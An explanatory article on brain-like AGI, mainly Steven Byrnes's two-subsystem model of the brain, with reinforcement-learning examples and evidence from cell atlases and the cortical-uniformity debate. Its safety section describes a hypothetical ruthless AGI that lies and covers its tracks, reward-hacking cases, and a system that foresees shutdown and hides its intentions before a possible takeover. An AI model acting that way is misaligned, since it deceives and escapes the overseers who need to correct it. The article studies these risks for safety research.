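# Brain-like artificial general intelligence and its safety

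## What brain-like AGI is and what has to be decided about it

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) would learn and make decisions by the same main principles as the human brain. AGI is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans do, including learning new fields on its own. No one has built a brain-like AGI, though some researchers are working towards one.

Much of the writing on how to make such a system safe comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, a Californian foundation. His main work is *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen online posts first published in 2022 and revised several times since. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), a summary of one revision, he writes that AGI could, for example, write a business plan, found the company and grow it over some years to a billion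 dollars in annual revenue without any human help, which the language models of the time could not do. Byrnes studies brain-like AGI as a danger, as other people study earthquakes. He does not recommend building it, and he expects that it would probably kill everyone.

By his definition, a system is brain-like if it has the algorithmic ingredients that give people common sense and the ability to figure things out, whether programmers take those ingredients from neuroscience or reinvent them without looking at a brain. The definition covers how the system learns but leaves its motives open. In *Two subsystems* (2026), the third post of the series, Byrnes argues that a squirrel's cortex and a human cortex learn in roughly the same way, and that the two animals behave differently mainly because their brains reward different things. The human brain might reward high social status, and the squirrel's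 might reward burying nuts in autumn. A company could likewise build a human-like learner and reward it for increasing a bank balance.

Some critics object that intelligence needs a body, so a brain on a chip is an incoherent idea. Byrnes answers that programmers could add whatever aspects of a body turn out to matter, using a robot, a simulated body or artificial hormone signals. He also cites the poet Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who wrote acclaimed books despite lifelong quadriplegia. Nolan could still see, hear and feel, so his case shows that intelligence can do without most movement, but not that it can do without a body.

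### Brain emulation, neuromorphic chips and borrowed parts

Brain emulation means running a computer model of one particular brain, accurate enough to behave as that brain would. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the work into recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure, and then building the model and giving it a body. Ordinary brain scans such as fMRI and EEG cannot pick out single neurons, so emulation needs finer recordings. It also needs a wiring diagram that shows individual synapses, the junctions between neurons.

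Researchers now have such diagrams for very small animals, but even for a fly, a wiring map is some way short of an emulation. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google made with the HHMI Janelia research centre and other partners. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026), and hobbyists soon posted videos of virtual flies playing Doom and other video games. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. In the video of Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, the virtual fly had overtrained on one track and made little use of what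 it saw.

The programmers of a brain-like AGI would copy the way the brain learns and let the system acquire its own knowledge, so they would not need a map of anyone's brain at this level of detail. Programmers already work like this when they train an image classifier. They understand the training method, but they cannot explain what each of the millions of numbers in the finished network does. The difference from emulation also matters for safety, because a faithful emulation would keep the character of the person whose brain it copied, whereas a brain-like AGI would start with whatever drives its programmers wrote.

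Neuromorphic chips are processors whose circuits imitate neurons, usually by exchanging brief electrical pulses. A brain-like AGI could run on ordinary processors instead, and neuromorphic chips could also run programs that are not brain-like.

Engineers have also borrowed single ideas from the brain. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay on Byrnes's work, reports that DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games drew on hippocampal replay, the brain's way of rehearsing past experience. A language model with a memory store patterned on the hippocampus would be another example. Byrnes's main criterion for calling a system brain-like is that the whole system learns from reward and plans with a learned model of the world, so one borrowed part is not enough.

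### The parts of the brain

Arguments about brain-like AGI keep returning to a few brain regions and one chemical.

| Name | What it does |
|---|---|
| Cortex | The folded outer layer of the brain. It builds a model of the world and produces thoughts and plans. |
| Striatum | A structure deep beneath the cortex. It learns which thoughts and actions tend to turn out well. |
| Amygdala | A small region near the striatum. It learns which situations call for reactions such as fear. |
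| Cerebellum | The dense, folded structure at the back of the head. It learns to time and adjust movements. |
| Hypothalamus | A tiny region at the base of the brain. It tracks needs such as food and warmth, and has cell groups that drive aggression, mating and parenting. |
| Brainstem | The stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. It runs breathing, reflexes and fast reactions to threats. |
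| Dopamine | A chemical that neurons use as a signal. Some dopamine neurons respond when events turn out better or worse than expected. |

These descriptions are simplified, and neuroscientists dispute some of them. Byrnes treats the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum as a learning system. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which are mostly hardwired, steer that system with built-in drives. General intelligence does not seem to need every part, since he mentions a man who has no cerebellum and holds down a job.

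### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward. Suppose a programmer places a robot at the start of a corridor that leads to a junction, where the robot can turn left into a room with a charger or right into an empty room. Entering either room ends the run. The programmer writes a reward function, which is code that gives the robot's current situation a score of 1 if it has reached the charger and 0 otherwise.

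At first the robot turns at random. The reward arrives only at the end of a run, so the robot needs some way to judge the earlier steps. For this it keeps a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from each place. After every step it works out how wrong its estimate was:

error = reward + 0.9 × (value of the new place) − (value of the old place)

The 0.9 makes later reward count slightly less than immediate reward. The robot then adds half the error to its estimate for the old place.

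All the estimates start at zero, and the value of the two rooms stays there because nothing follows them. On the first run, the robot reaches the junction, happens to turn left and finds the charger. The error on that last step is 1, so the value of the junction rises to 0.5. On the second run, the robot gets an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 when it moves from the start to the junction, so the value of the start rises to 0.225. It turns left again, and the value of the junction rises to 0.75. The start and the junction give no reward themselves, but they have gained value because they lead to the charger.

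The critic is the part of the program that keeps these estimates. Another part, the actor, chooses the moves and learns from the same error. If the robot now turns right into the empty room, the error is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, and the actor becomes less likely to turn right again. This is called actor-critic learning. One reason to think the brain does something similar is that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely match such prediction errors, as Asterisk's essay notes.

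So far the robot learns only by trying things. It could also learn a world model, a picture of what leads to what. Suppose it has noticed a side door near the start that opens into the charging room. If someone blocks the left turn, a robot with a world model can work out that the side door is another way in and use it on the first attempt. Model-based reinforcement learning combines this kind of planning with learning from reward. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a model-based, actor-critic learner of a kind no one has invented yet.

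A small change in the reward function can transform what such a system becomes. In *We need a field of reward function design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. It gets better and better at winning if the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and at losing if the programmer swaps the signs.

Whether the brain does reinforcement learning is controversial, as Byrnes says. He accepts that it does not run any of the reinforcement learning algorithms that AI researchers now publish. He uses the term in an older sense from psychology, in which an animal tends to repeat what has worked out well for it. Byrnes reports that his friend Eli Sennesh, a neuroscientist, objects that the term suggests reward is in the environment, when the brain has to compute it from internal signals. Sennesh also objects that the term suggests the brain, like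 the robot, maximises a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less.

Amitai Shenhav, whose laboratory studies how people make decisions, has broader doubts. SensorimotorAI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026) summarises a talk in which he said that his laboratory's models work well for constrained tasks but face fundamental obstacles in real life, such as when someone drives while adjusting the radio and talking to a child in the back seat. He also suggested that the brain may not represent goals explicitly. If he is right, the robot is a poor model of human motivation. Engineers could still build a powerful system that works like the robot, and they would still have to choose its reward function, but they would learn less from human behaviour about how the system would turn out.

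### How developers train language models

Developers first train a language model to imitate an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word, and the training procedure then changes the numbers slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. Afterwards developers adjust the model with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, where the reward may come from human ratings, from automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests, or from another language model that compares the answer with a written set of principles. In the standard design, the numbers then stay fixed while people use the model, whereas a brain-like AGI would go on learning.

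Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, and concludes that what keeps them fairly well behaved will not carry over to brain-like AGI. A commenter on *We need a field of reward function design* disagreed, arguing that text training gives a model a range of possible behaviour and reinforcement learning then selects from it. In the commenter's view, alignment (giving an AI the motivations its designers intend) comes mostly from reinforcement learning. The commenter also expects later language models to share several important features with brain-like systems. The more of a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, the more Byrnes's worries about reward functions also apply to it.

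### What code to put in the reward function

Byrnes poses the safety question through a scenario in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). In the scenario, someone has worked out how the cortex and related brain areas produce human intelligence, and a brain-like AGI is running in a research setting. The AGI is already powerful, and there are straightforward ways to make it much more powerful. It is also ruthless. It pursues its goal by any effective means, with no concern for people, and lies and covers its tracks when that helps. The programmers know this but cannot fix it, so they ask Byrnes what code to write for the reward function and how to train and test the system.

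Byrnes adds several assumptions that leave little time for an answer. He assumes that training takes far less computing power than most people expect, so governments would find it very hard to track. He also assumes that other groups will build the same thing within a year or two, perhaps within months, and that campaigns to pause AI development have already failed. He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction, and he is looking for the least hopeless plan. None of these assumptions follows from the definition of brain-like AGI. If training needed vast data centres, governments could watch it more easily, and a project might have years to test a reward function before a rival caught up.

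Byrnes considers the reward function by far the most important place for programmers to intervene. They also control the system's early training environment, but he expects that influence to fade because the system keeps learning after deployment. He compares the system to a child who grows up, moves to a distant city and finds that different habits suit life there. A commenter on the same 2025 post argued that the reward function is only one part of the design, and that no single score looks stable once a capable system optimises it hard. Byrnes accepts that a good enough reward function may not exist, and says that this would also be worth knowing.

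*The technical alignment problem* (2026), the tenth post in Byrnes's series, defines that problem as giving an AGI the motivations its designers had in mind. Byrnes leaves open which motivations the designers should choose. He also separates alignment from safety, which concerns what the system does, since a well-meaning AGI could still cause a catastrophe by mistake.

Alignment can fail because the reward function scores the wrong thing. If the programmer in the corridor example rewards the robot for touching the charger's metal plate, it may learn to tap the plate without charging. Lying is a harder case. A programmer may mean to penalise an AI for lying, but the penalty applies only when someone catches the lie, so the code actually penalises getting caught. *The alignment problem*, an earlier version of the tenth post, uses the term "outer alignment" for a match between the reward function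 and what the designers want.

A system can also learn to value something other than what its reward function rewards. Suppose the charger stood under a blue lamp throughout training. The robot's value function may come to rate the lamp highly, and if someone moves the lamp to the empty room, the robot will follow it there. Byrnes calls this mismatch between a correct reward function and the learned values a failure of inner alignment. The two problems need different remedies, since rewriting a reward function that is already correct does not fix the learned values. But Byrnes favours reward functions that depend on what the system is thinking as well as on what it does, and he says the distinction between the two problems more or less disappears for those.

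The robot will unlearn its mistake after a few wasted trips, but an AGI might not give its programmers the chance to correct it. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of the series *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment*, uses the term "distributional leap" for the move from training to a situation in which the AI could take over. Programmers cannot safely test beforehand how the AI will behave in that situation. At present they deal with both kinds of failure by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off, change something and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while and then fail abruptly, once a system plans well enough to foresee that its programmers might switch it off and to hide its intentions from them.

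Anyone who directs such a project, or has to judge one, faces these decisions:

1. What to copy from the brain, what to leave the system to learn, and how closely to follow the biology.
2. How much computing power to expect, and whether outsiders could use it to keep track of the project.
3. How to plan for the possibility that AGI based on language models arrives first.
4. What reward function to write.
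5. Whether to build in human-like social drives, and how to find the brain circuits behind them.
6. How to inspect what the system has learned.
7. Which neuroscience findings to publish.
8. Whether to prefer a brain-like AGI to a language model, given how hard each would be to align.

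## The blueprint: a learning system steered by built-in drives

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that learn, such as the cortex and striatum, the Learning Subsystem. They acquire nearly all their content during a lifetime and make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. He calls the rest, which is mostly hardwired and consists chiefly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It runs reflexes and supplies innate drives, the built-in rules that make some situations rewarding and others unpleasant. It is a long collection of rules for specific occasions, such as getting goosebumps when cold. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that attaches a certain form if the customer lives in Texas.

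Neuroscientists disagree about whether the cortex starts with no useful content. Byrnes assumes it does, and this creates a problem for his model. Genes can connect a hunger circuit to taste signals from the tongue, which arrive along the same nerves in everyone. But they cannot connect it to the idea of a canteen, because no one is born with that idea and the neurons that come to represent it differ from person to person.

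Part of Byrnes's answer is that the Steering Subsystem has simple senses of its own. The superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem, processes vision separately from the visual cortex. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when it detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. This circuit works from birth, which is useful when the first mistake could be fatal. Byrnes proposes that thought assessors handle everything a person has to learn about. These are learned predictors that translate a thought into signals the hardwired circuits can use.

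### A trip to the canteen

Suppose an office worker is hungry and it is nearly one o'clock. Her cortex produces the thought "I'll go down to the canteen". Byrnes uses "thought" to mean whatever the cortex is doing at that moment, including what she sees and plans. Her senses limit which thoughts she can have, so she can imagine a sandwich on her empty desk but cannot believe she sees one.

The thought assessors take this activity as their input. Byrnes suspects that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and neighbouring areas, including part of the amygdala. Each predicts a different signal in the Steering Subsystem, such as the taste of food, salivation, or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. Another predicts whether the thought is good or bad overall, which Byrnes calls its valence. This assessor plays the role of the critic in reinforcement learning.

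The hypothalamus and brainstem can use a number that means "food soon", even though they have no concept of a canteen. They combine the assessors' predictions with what they sense directly, such as the worker's low energy reserves, and send back the actual valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and she stands up. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.

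She may then think of finishing an email first. Byrnes argues that people compare such plans largely one after another, because each plan involves activity across much of the cortex and two plans would need the same neurons. He cites recordings from rats at a fork in a maze, in which cells in the hippocampus represented first one route and then the other.

When she eats, taste signals give her brainstem direct evidence that something good has happened. This evidence overrides the assessors' predictions, and the difference between the predicted and actual signals trains the assessors. Her cortex also becomes more likely to produce similar thoughts in future.

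### How an assessor learns

*The short-term predictor* (2026), the fourth post in Byrnes's series, explains the learning rule with the example of a golfer who often gets hit in the face half a second after someone shouts "Fore!" A circuit in the golfer's brain receives many signals, strengthens its connections to the ones that tend to arrive about 0.3 seconds before the blow, and learns to ignore the rest. Soon the golfer flinches at the shout. Learning this way is faster than learning from reward, because the blow shows what the circuit's output should have been, while a bad reward shows only that something went wrong.

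A single number is enough to show the process for the office worker. Let V be an assessor's prediction of food when she thinks of going to the canteen, and let r be the signal from her brainstem, which is 1 when she eats there. After each visit, the assessor corrects a fifth of its error:

V ← V + 0.2 × (r − V)

V is 0 on her first day, when she follows a colleague downstairs. The error is 1, so V rises to 0.2. On the second visit the error is 0.8, so V rises by 0.16, to 0.36. It reaches about 0.49 after the third visit and about 0.89 after the tenth. If the canteen is shut on the eleventh day, r is 0 and V drops to about 0.71. The rate of 0.2 is only illustrative, and a real assessor might learn much faster.

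The walk downstairs takes a few minutes, and no food signal arrives on the way, so something else has to keep her walking. Byrnes proposes that when the hypothalamus and brainstem have no evidence of their own, they return the assessor's prediction as if it were the actual signal. He calls this "defer-to-predictor mode". With V at 0.89, the signal on the stairs is almost as strong as the one she gets from eating. The prediction does not fade, because the returned signal equals it and the error is zero. The prediction changes when she eats, or when so much time passes without food that the brainstem overrides it.

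An early prediction can also train an even earlier one, as the value of the junction did for the robot in the corridor. If the office begins to ring a bell before lunch, the bell makes her think of the canteen, and that thought already has a prediction of 0.89. The assessor's response to the bell then rises from 0 to 0.2 × 0.89, or about 0.18, before she has eaten anything. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues saw a comparable shift in monkeys in the 1990s. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before juice, its dopamine neurons responded to the light and no longer to the juice. Textbook reinforcement learning predicts the same shift, so these recordings are not evidence for Byrnes's version over the standard one.

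The two versions also differ in how quickly they learn to value earlier steps. The robot passed value back by only one step on each run. If the brain did this in steps of 0.3 seconds, a person would need roughly ten million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes argues that the brain avoids this problem because an idea such as "I'm getting lunch" stays active from the desk to the first bite. An assessor that learns to respond to the idea at the table will therefore also respond to it at the desk, perhaps after a single lunch.

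Byrnes also thinks that the brain's value function mostly estimates the next actual reward, whereas the textbook version adds up all future rewards and discounts the later ones. His example is that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty. This partly answers Sennesh's objection that brains do not maximise a discounted sum. Byrnes holds the view tentatively, since a textbook system with a more complicated reward function could behave the same way.

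Byrnes sees a possible downward override in a story by the therapist David Burns. As a schoolboy afraid of heights, Burns stood terrified at the top of a 12-foot ladder for about 15 minutes, until the fear suddenly left and did not come back. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem shut down an alarm that had gone on too long, and that the resulting error retrained predictors in the amygdala. The story fits the model, though it is one man's recollection and other theories of exposure therapy could also explain it.

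### Evidence for hardwired drives and many training signals

Byrnes's main example of a hardwired drive is hunger. AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, become active when an animal is short of food. In his account, these cells produce the feeling of hunger, make food rewarding, and reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson reported in 2011 that when they used light to switch on these neurons in mice, the animals began eating within minutes, without training. The experiment shows that a small hardwired group of neurons can set off a complex behaviour. Byrnes's model also needs such groups to send the signals that train the rest of the brain, which this experiment does not show.

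A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge bears more directly on the assessors. Rats learned that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they kept away from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it, although they had never tasted the salt in that state. A single learned value for the lever would have kept them away. Byrnes explains the result with a separate assessor that predicts the taste of salt. In his account, when the body lacks salt, the hypothalamus responds to that prediction by overriding the lever's bad overall value.

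The Asterisk essay adds evidence from other animals. A fruit fly has about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its main centre for learning. This resembles a set of assessors with separate training signals. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond according to how closely a sung note matches the song of an adult tutor. The reward depends on comparing the note with a song the bird has memorised, so a hardwired circuit must somehow be using learned information. Neither finding shows that mammals use thought assessors to supply such information.

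### What the cell atlases show

If evolution built many specific rules into the hypothalamus and brainstem, those regions should contain many specialised cell types. A general-purpose learning system could work with fewer types, repeated many times.

In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published what was then the largest survey of cell types in the human brain. They extracted the nuclei of more than three million cells, about two million of them neurons, measured which genes were active in each, and used software to group the cells by similarity. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* lists 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, from about 100 dissections in three donors, and notes high diversity among neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the brainstem and hypothalamus had many more types of neuron than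 the cortex. Siletti said that this surprised the team a little and probably reflects how complex the brainstem's circuitry is.

Atlases of the mouse brain show a similar pattern. Asterisk's essay reports a disproportionate share of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, apparently based on *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023). Another team imaged about ten million cells for the *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* and found less diversity of cell types in the cortex, hippocampus and striatum, which Byrnes counts as learners. The match is imperfect, because the pallidum was also less diverse, and Asterisk's essay lists it as a contributor to the Steering Subsystem.

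These counts are less certain than they look, because a type here is a cluster of cells with similar gene activity, and the number of clusters depends on how many cells a team samples and how finely its software divides them. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* lists 5,322 types for the mouse, well above Siletti's figure for humans, and differences in method may explain much of that gap. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* describes how the number of proposed types within one class of cortical neuron doubled or tripled from one study to the next. More thorough sampling could also add types below the cortex. *A marmoset brain cell census* sampled the neocortex most thoroughly and included only small portions of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Siletti's donors were all men, except for one woman who, according to Scientific American, was the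 source of a piece of motor cortex, so the survey can't be used to measure how much drive circuits vary between the sexes.

Even a perfect count of cell types would not settle whether Byrnes's division of the brain is correct. The brainstem controls breathing, swallowing and eye movements, among other things, so any theory would predict a variety of cells there. Gene activity does not show which cells send rewards or whether thought assessors exist. It also cannot show that the cortex starts without useful content, because genes could wire a few types of cell into very specific circuits. The atlases make Byrnes's division more plausible, but they would look much the same under several rival theories.

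### Two related designs

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who wrote Asterisk's essay, had proposed something similar in 2016 with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording. They suggested that evolution has given the brain many cost functions, each suited to training a particular part of the cortex. A cost function is a score that a learning system tries to reduce.

One example in the essay is a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how infants might learn to recognise hands. The infant starts with a simple built-in detector for one object setting another in motion. Whatever causes the motion is usually a hand, so the detector can label examples of hands for a learning system. Once the infant recognises hands, it can use them as a training signal for learning where people are looking, since people tend to look at what their hands are doing.

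In Byrnes's model, most of the special signals train the assessors, while the cortex learns mainly from predicting its sensory input and from one overall reward. If the cortex instead needs many special signals in the right order, a system built with only a general learner and a simple reward might never become intelligent. Marblestone has since adopted much of Byrnes's account, though he calls its details far from validated and thinks proper tests would need large brain-mapping projects lasting years.

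Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, described an engineering design with a similar division in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its intrinsic cost module scores how bad the agent's present or predicted state is, as pain and hunger do in animals, and training never changes it. A second module, the trainable critic, learns to estimate future intrinsic cost from a memory of past states and the costs that followed them. To plan, the system proposes a series of actions and uses its world model to predict the results. The intrinsic cost module and the critic score those results, and the system adjusts the actions to lower the total cost.

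LeCun's intrinsic cost and critic correspond roughly to Byrnes's Steering Subsystem and valence assessor. But the intrinsic cost takes the world model's predicted state as its input. That is easy to arrange if the state includes a battery level. It is much harder if the cost must depend on whether a person is in distress, because the world model learns its own way of representing people and no one has labelled those representations. Byrnes's other assessors are meant to address this difficulty, and he argues that LeCun's design leaves the alignment problem unsolved.

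### Objections to the division

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a hardwired part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. Some critics think this boundary is too sharp, because the hypothalamus and brainstem also change with experience. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes answers that nearly every program stores values that change. A video game, for example, keeps track of a player's health without learning how to play. A hardwired circuit can likewise adjust a few settings without building up knowledge from scratch.

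A commenter on *The short-term predictor* suggested a mixed design, in which a predictor has some useful connections at birth and improves on them later. The example was the newborn opossum, which climbs into its mother's pouch and finds a teat after a gestation of only 11 to 13 days. Byrnes thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus could produce this behavior alone, and cites a 1982 study in which infant rats without a cortex appeared to suckle normally. He grants that the study is inconclusive, because the operation left other parts of the Learning Subsystem in place. He also mentions fruit fly cells that might have the mixed design.

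Byrnes says that mixed predictors would make little difference to his conclusions, since the brain would still need a learning algorithm and signals to train it. That is a fair answer for an engineer, who can choose how much to build in. It also makes the model harder to test, because finding innate content in the Learning Subsystem would not be strong evidence against it. The location of a drive can be uncertain too. When a reader asked whether curiosity might arise from how the cortex is organised, Byrnes replied that if a circuit links the two subsystems, it is somewhat arbitrary which one it is attributed to.

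The amygdala is hard to classify. LeCun compares it to his fixed intrinsic cost, while Byrnes puts it in the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes still expects genes to determine where each small group of amygdala cells sends its output, for example to a circuit for goosebumps, and which signal trains it. He thinks a person learns only which situations activate the group. He cites a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues, who found that two groups of amygdala cells with different embryonic origins respond to different things and connect to different targets. But they concluded that male mice have a hardwired aggression circuit in the amygdala, which suggests that genes also determine some of the triggers.

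The striatum does not fit neatly either. Many neuroscientists give it a role in selecting actions, so the region that Byrnes treats mainly as a critic may also be part of the actor. He accepts that action selection happens there alongside the evaluation of thoughts. He has also revised his account of the anatomy several times. In 2024 he removed much of it as incorrect, and he dropped one piece of evidence about dopamine after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw corrected him. A programmer could still write separate modules for the two jobs. The problem is more serious for anyone who wants to find the circuits behind a human drive and copy them, because they might look in the wrong place if they relied on the model.

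Other critics see a resemblance to the triune brain, a theory that Paul MacLean developed and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. It held that evolution added an emotional mammalian brain, and then a rational neocortex, on top of a reptilian core. Biologists have since rejected it, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers. Byrnes agrees that the theory is wrong and admits that his own resembles it, but he replies that the two subsystems in his theory are both ancient and have grown more elaborate together. He thinks even insects may have a version of each.

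In Byrnes's model, a hunger striker's desire for food and desire for freedom both come ultimately from innate drives, so the two subsystems don't correspond to reason and base urges. The cortex works out how to satisfy both desires, but a person would have no reason to prefer freedom to an arbitrary activity like ironing banknotes if nothing in the Steering Subsystem made the thought of freedom feel good.

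## What to learn and what to build in: the dispute over the neocortex

Byrnes's model depends on the claim that the cortex begins life with no useful content, which many evolutionary psychologists reject. Most of the dispute concerns the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. Anyone who builds a brain-like AGI has to take a position on this question because it affects what they need to build. If the neocortex starts out empty, a project can write a learning algorithm and train it. If evolution has already supplied some knowledge of objects, people or language, the project has to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

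### Three claims about the cortex

People often merge three claims:

- Every area of the cortex runs much the same algorithm. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed this in the 1970s, and Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to brain research, has popularised it. Its usual name is cortical uniformity.
- The cortex learns from scratch, so its output is useless to a young animal until it has learned something. Byrnes holds this view, as does the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly.
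- A few simple rules are enough to produce everything the cortex does.

Asterisk's essay, for example, treats the idea that the cortex starts out untrained as a reflection of cortical uniformity. But any of the three claims could be true without the others.

A cortex could learn from scratch without being uniform. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), the second post of his series, Byrnes writes that the cortex could have 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still meet his definition of learning from scratch, though he doubts that it does. His definition also lets genes fix the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns. Convolutional networks, which classify images, have built-in structure of this kind. Programmers design them on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, but the networks'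 connection strengths start at random, and they cannot recognise anything until they are trained.

A uniform cortex could also start with useful content. Programmers often copy a trained network and adjust the copies for different jobs, so every copy runs the same algorithm and none starts from nothing. Byrnes says he knows of no plausible way for one algorithm to do vision in one area and language in another unless it learns from scratch on different inputs. His argument is a good reason to expect a lot of learning, but areas could also inherit different starting points.

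Even if the cortex runs the same algorithm everywhere and starts empty, that algorithm might have hundreds of interacting parts. Byrnes argues that it must be fairly simple because people invented quantum mechanics, which is nothing like the problems their ancestors faced. He thinks they could only have done this with a method based on very general patterns, such as things being made of other things. His argument makes a general learning method likely, but the brain could also have specialised machinery.

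### Visual signals in the auditory cortex

The best-known evidence for uniformity comes from experiments on ferrets that Mriganka Sur and colleagues began in the 1980s. They surgically cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus of newborn ferrets, the relay that feeds the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the relay instead, so the auditory cortex developed while receiving visual signals.

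Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed four of these ferrets stripes at various angles and recorded which patches of cortex responded. Neurons in a normal visual cortex tend to respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and those that respond to the same angle sit together. The rewired auditory cortex had developed the same kind of map. Its neurons were as selective as those in the visual cortex of three normal ferrets, whereas the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the stripes.

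The rewired map was less orderly, with larger and less regular patches. It had 1.1 pinwheels (points where patches for all the different angles meet) per square millimetre, against 4.5 in normal visual cortex. The wiring within the cortex had changed too. When the experimenters traced the cells connected to a single spot, they found about 12 clusters in both rewired cortex and visual cortex, but only about four in normal auditory cortex.

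Sur's group later tested whether ferrets could use this cortex to see. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond in one way to sounds and in another to lights. According to *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023), destroying the usual visual pathway on the rewired side made little difference, but the ferrets' response to the lights collapsed when the experimenters also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. The ferrets could also use the new pathway to tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision.

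These results support uniformity, at least among the areas that first receive signals from the senses. They are weaker evidence for learning from scratch, because although visual signals clearly shaped the auditory cortex's wiring, the area may already have had useful structure when those signals arrived.

People who have been blind since early childhood provide similar evidence. Brain scans show activity in their visual cortex when they read Braille, while sighted people's visual cortex becomes less active during comparable touch tasks. To test whether blind readers used this activity, researchers in the 1990s disrupted it with magnetic pulses from a coil held against the head. Pulses over the visual cortex doubled blind readers' errors compared with pulses fired into the air, but did not impair sighted people's sense of touch.

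### Makin and Krakauer's reanalysis

The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer re-examined these experiments and concluded that the cortex never reorganises, even early in life. They define reorganisation as an area receiving a new kind of input, performing a computation it could not perform before, and affecting behaviour as a result. They accept that experience strengthens and weakens connections.

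The ferrets come closest to meeting this definition. But Makin and Krakauer point out that the surgeons supplied the new input, and that no one showed the animals using their map of angles. Detecting a light may need only the general signal processing that auditory cortex already performs on sound. Sur's group had similarly suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they get. This explanation removes the best example of an area changing its function, but it is also close to Mountcastle's proposal. Makin and Krakauer add that no one knows whether the experiment would work in the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure.

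They make a similar argument about the kittens that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied in the 1960s. Hubel and Wiesel sewed one of a newborn kitten's eyes shut for several months, after which nearly all the neurons they recorded in its visual cortex responded only to the other eye. Most of these neurons normally respond to both eyes, so the connections from the open eye were already there and only had to grow stronger. Textbooks often describe this change as the open eye taking over unused territory.

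The Braille experiment has other problems. Pulses over the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the area that senses and moves the reading hand, which is odd if the visual cortex was only assisting with touch. Repeated pulses also have effects beyond their target. Later researchers found that such pulses made it harder for blind people to process the meaning of words, so the reading errors may have had little to do with touch.

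Blind people's visual areas also seem to keep their usual specialities. One area that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people when they recognise a hand or posture by touch. Sighted people who learned Braille used an area associated with the visual form of words. In cats born deaf, a part of the auditory cortex that normally locates sounds helps locate objects by sight, but shutting down the primary auditory cortex does not affect vision.

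Most of this is compatible with Byrnes's view. In his view, genes determine which areas connect to which, so he would expect a given area to do much the same job in most people. The evidence counts more heavily against the idea that any patch of cortex could learn anything. Asterisk's essay comes close to this idea when it describes the cortex as having equal potential to learn driving or language.

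Children who gain their sight late are a harder case for him. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who had been blind since birth. The children could see something at once, and experienced the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. A visual cortex that had learned nothing about sight should not produce such an illusion immediately. Makin and Krakauer acknowledge that some light may have reached these children's eyes before surgery, but they cite a study of fish that developed working visual circuits without any neural activity to guide them. Fish have no neocortex, so the study does not show that a neocortex can do the same.

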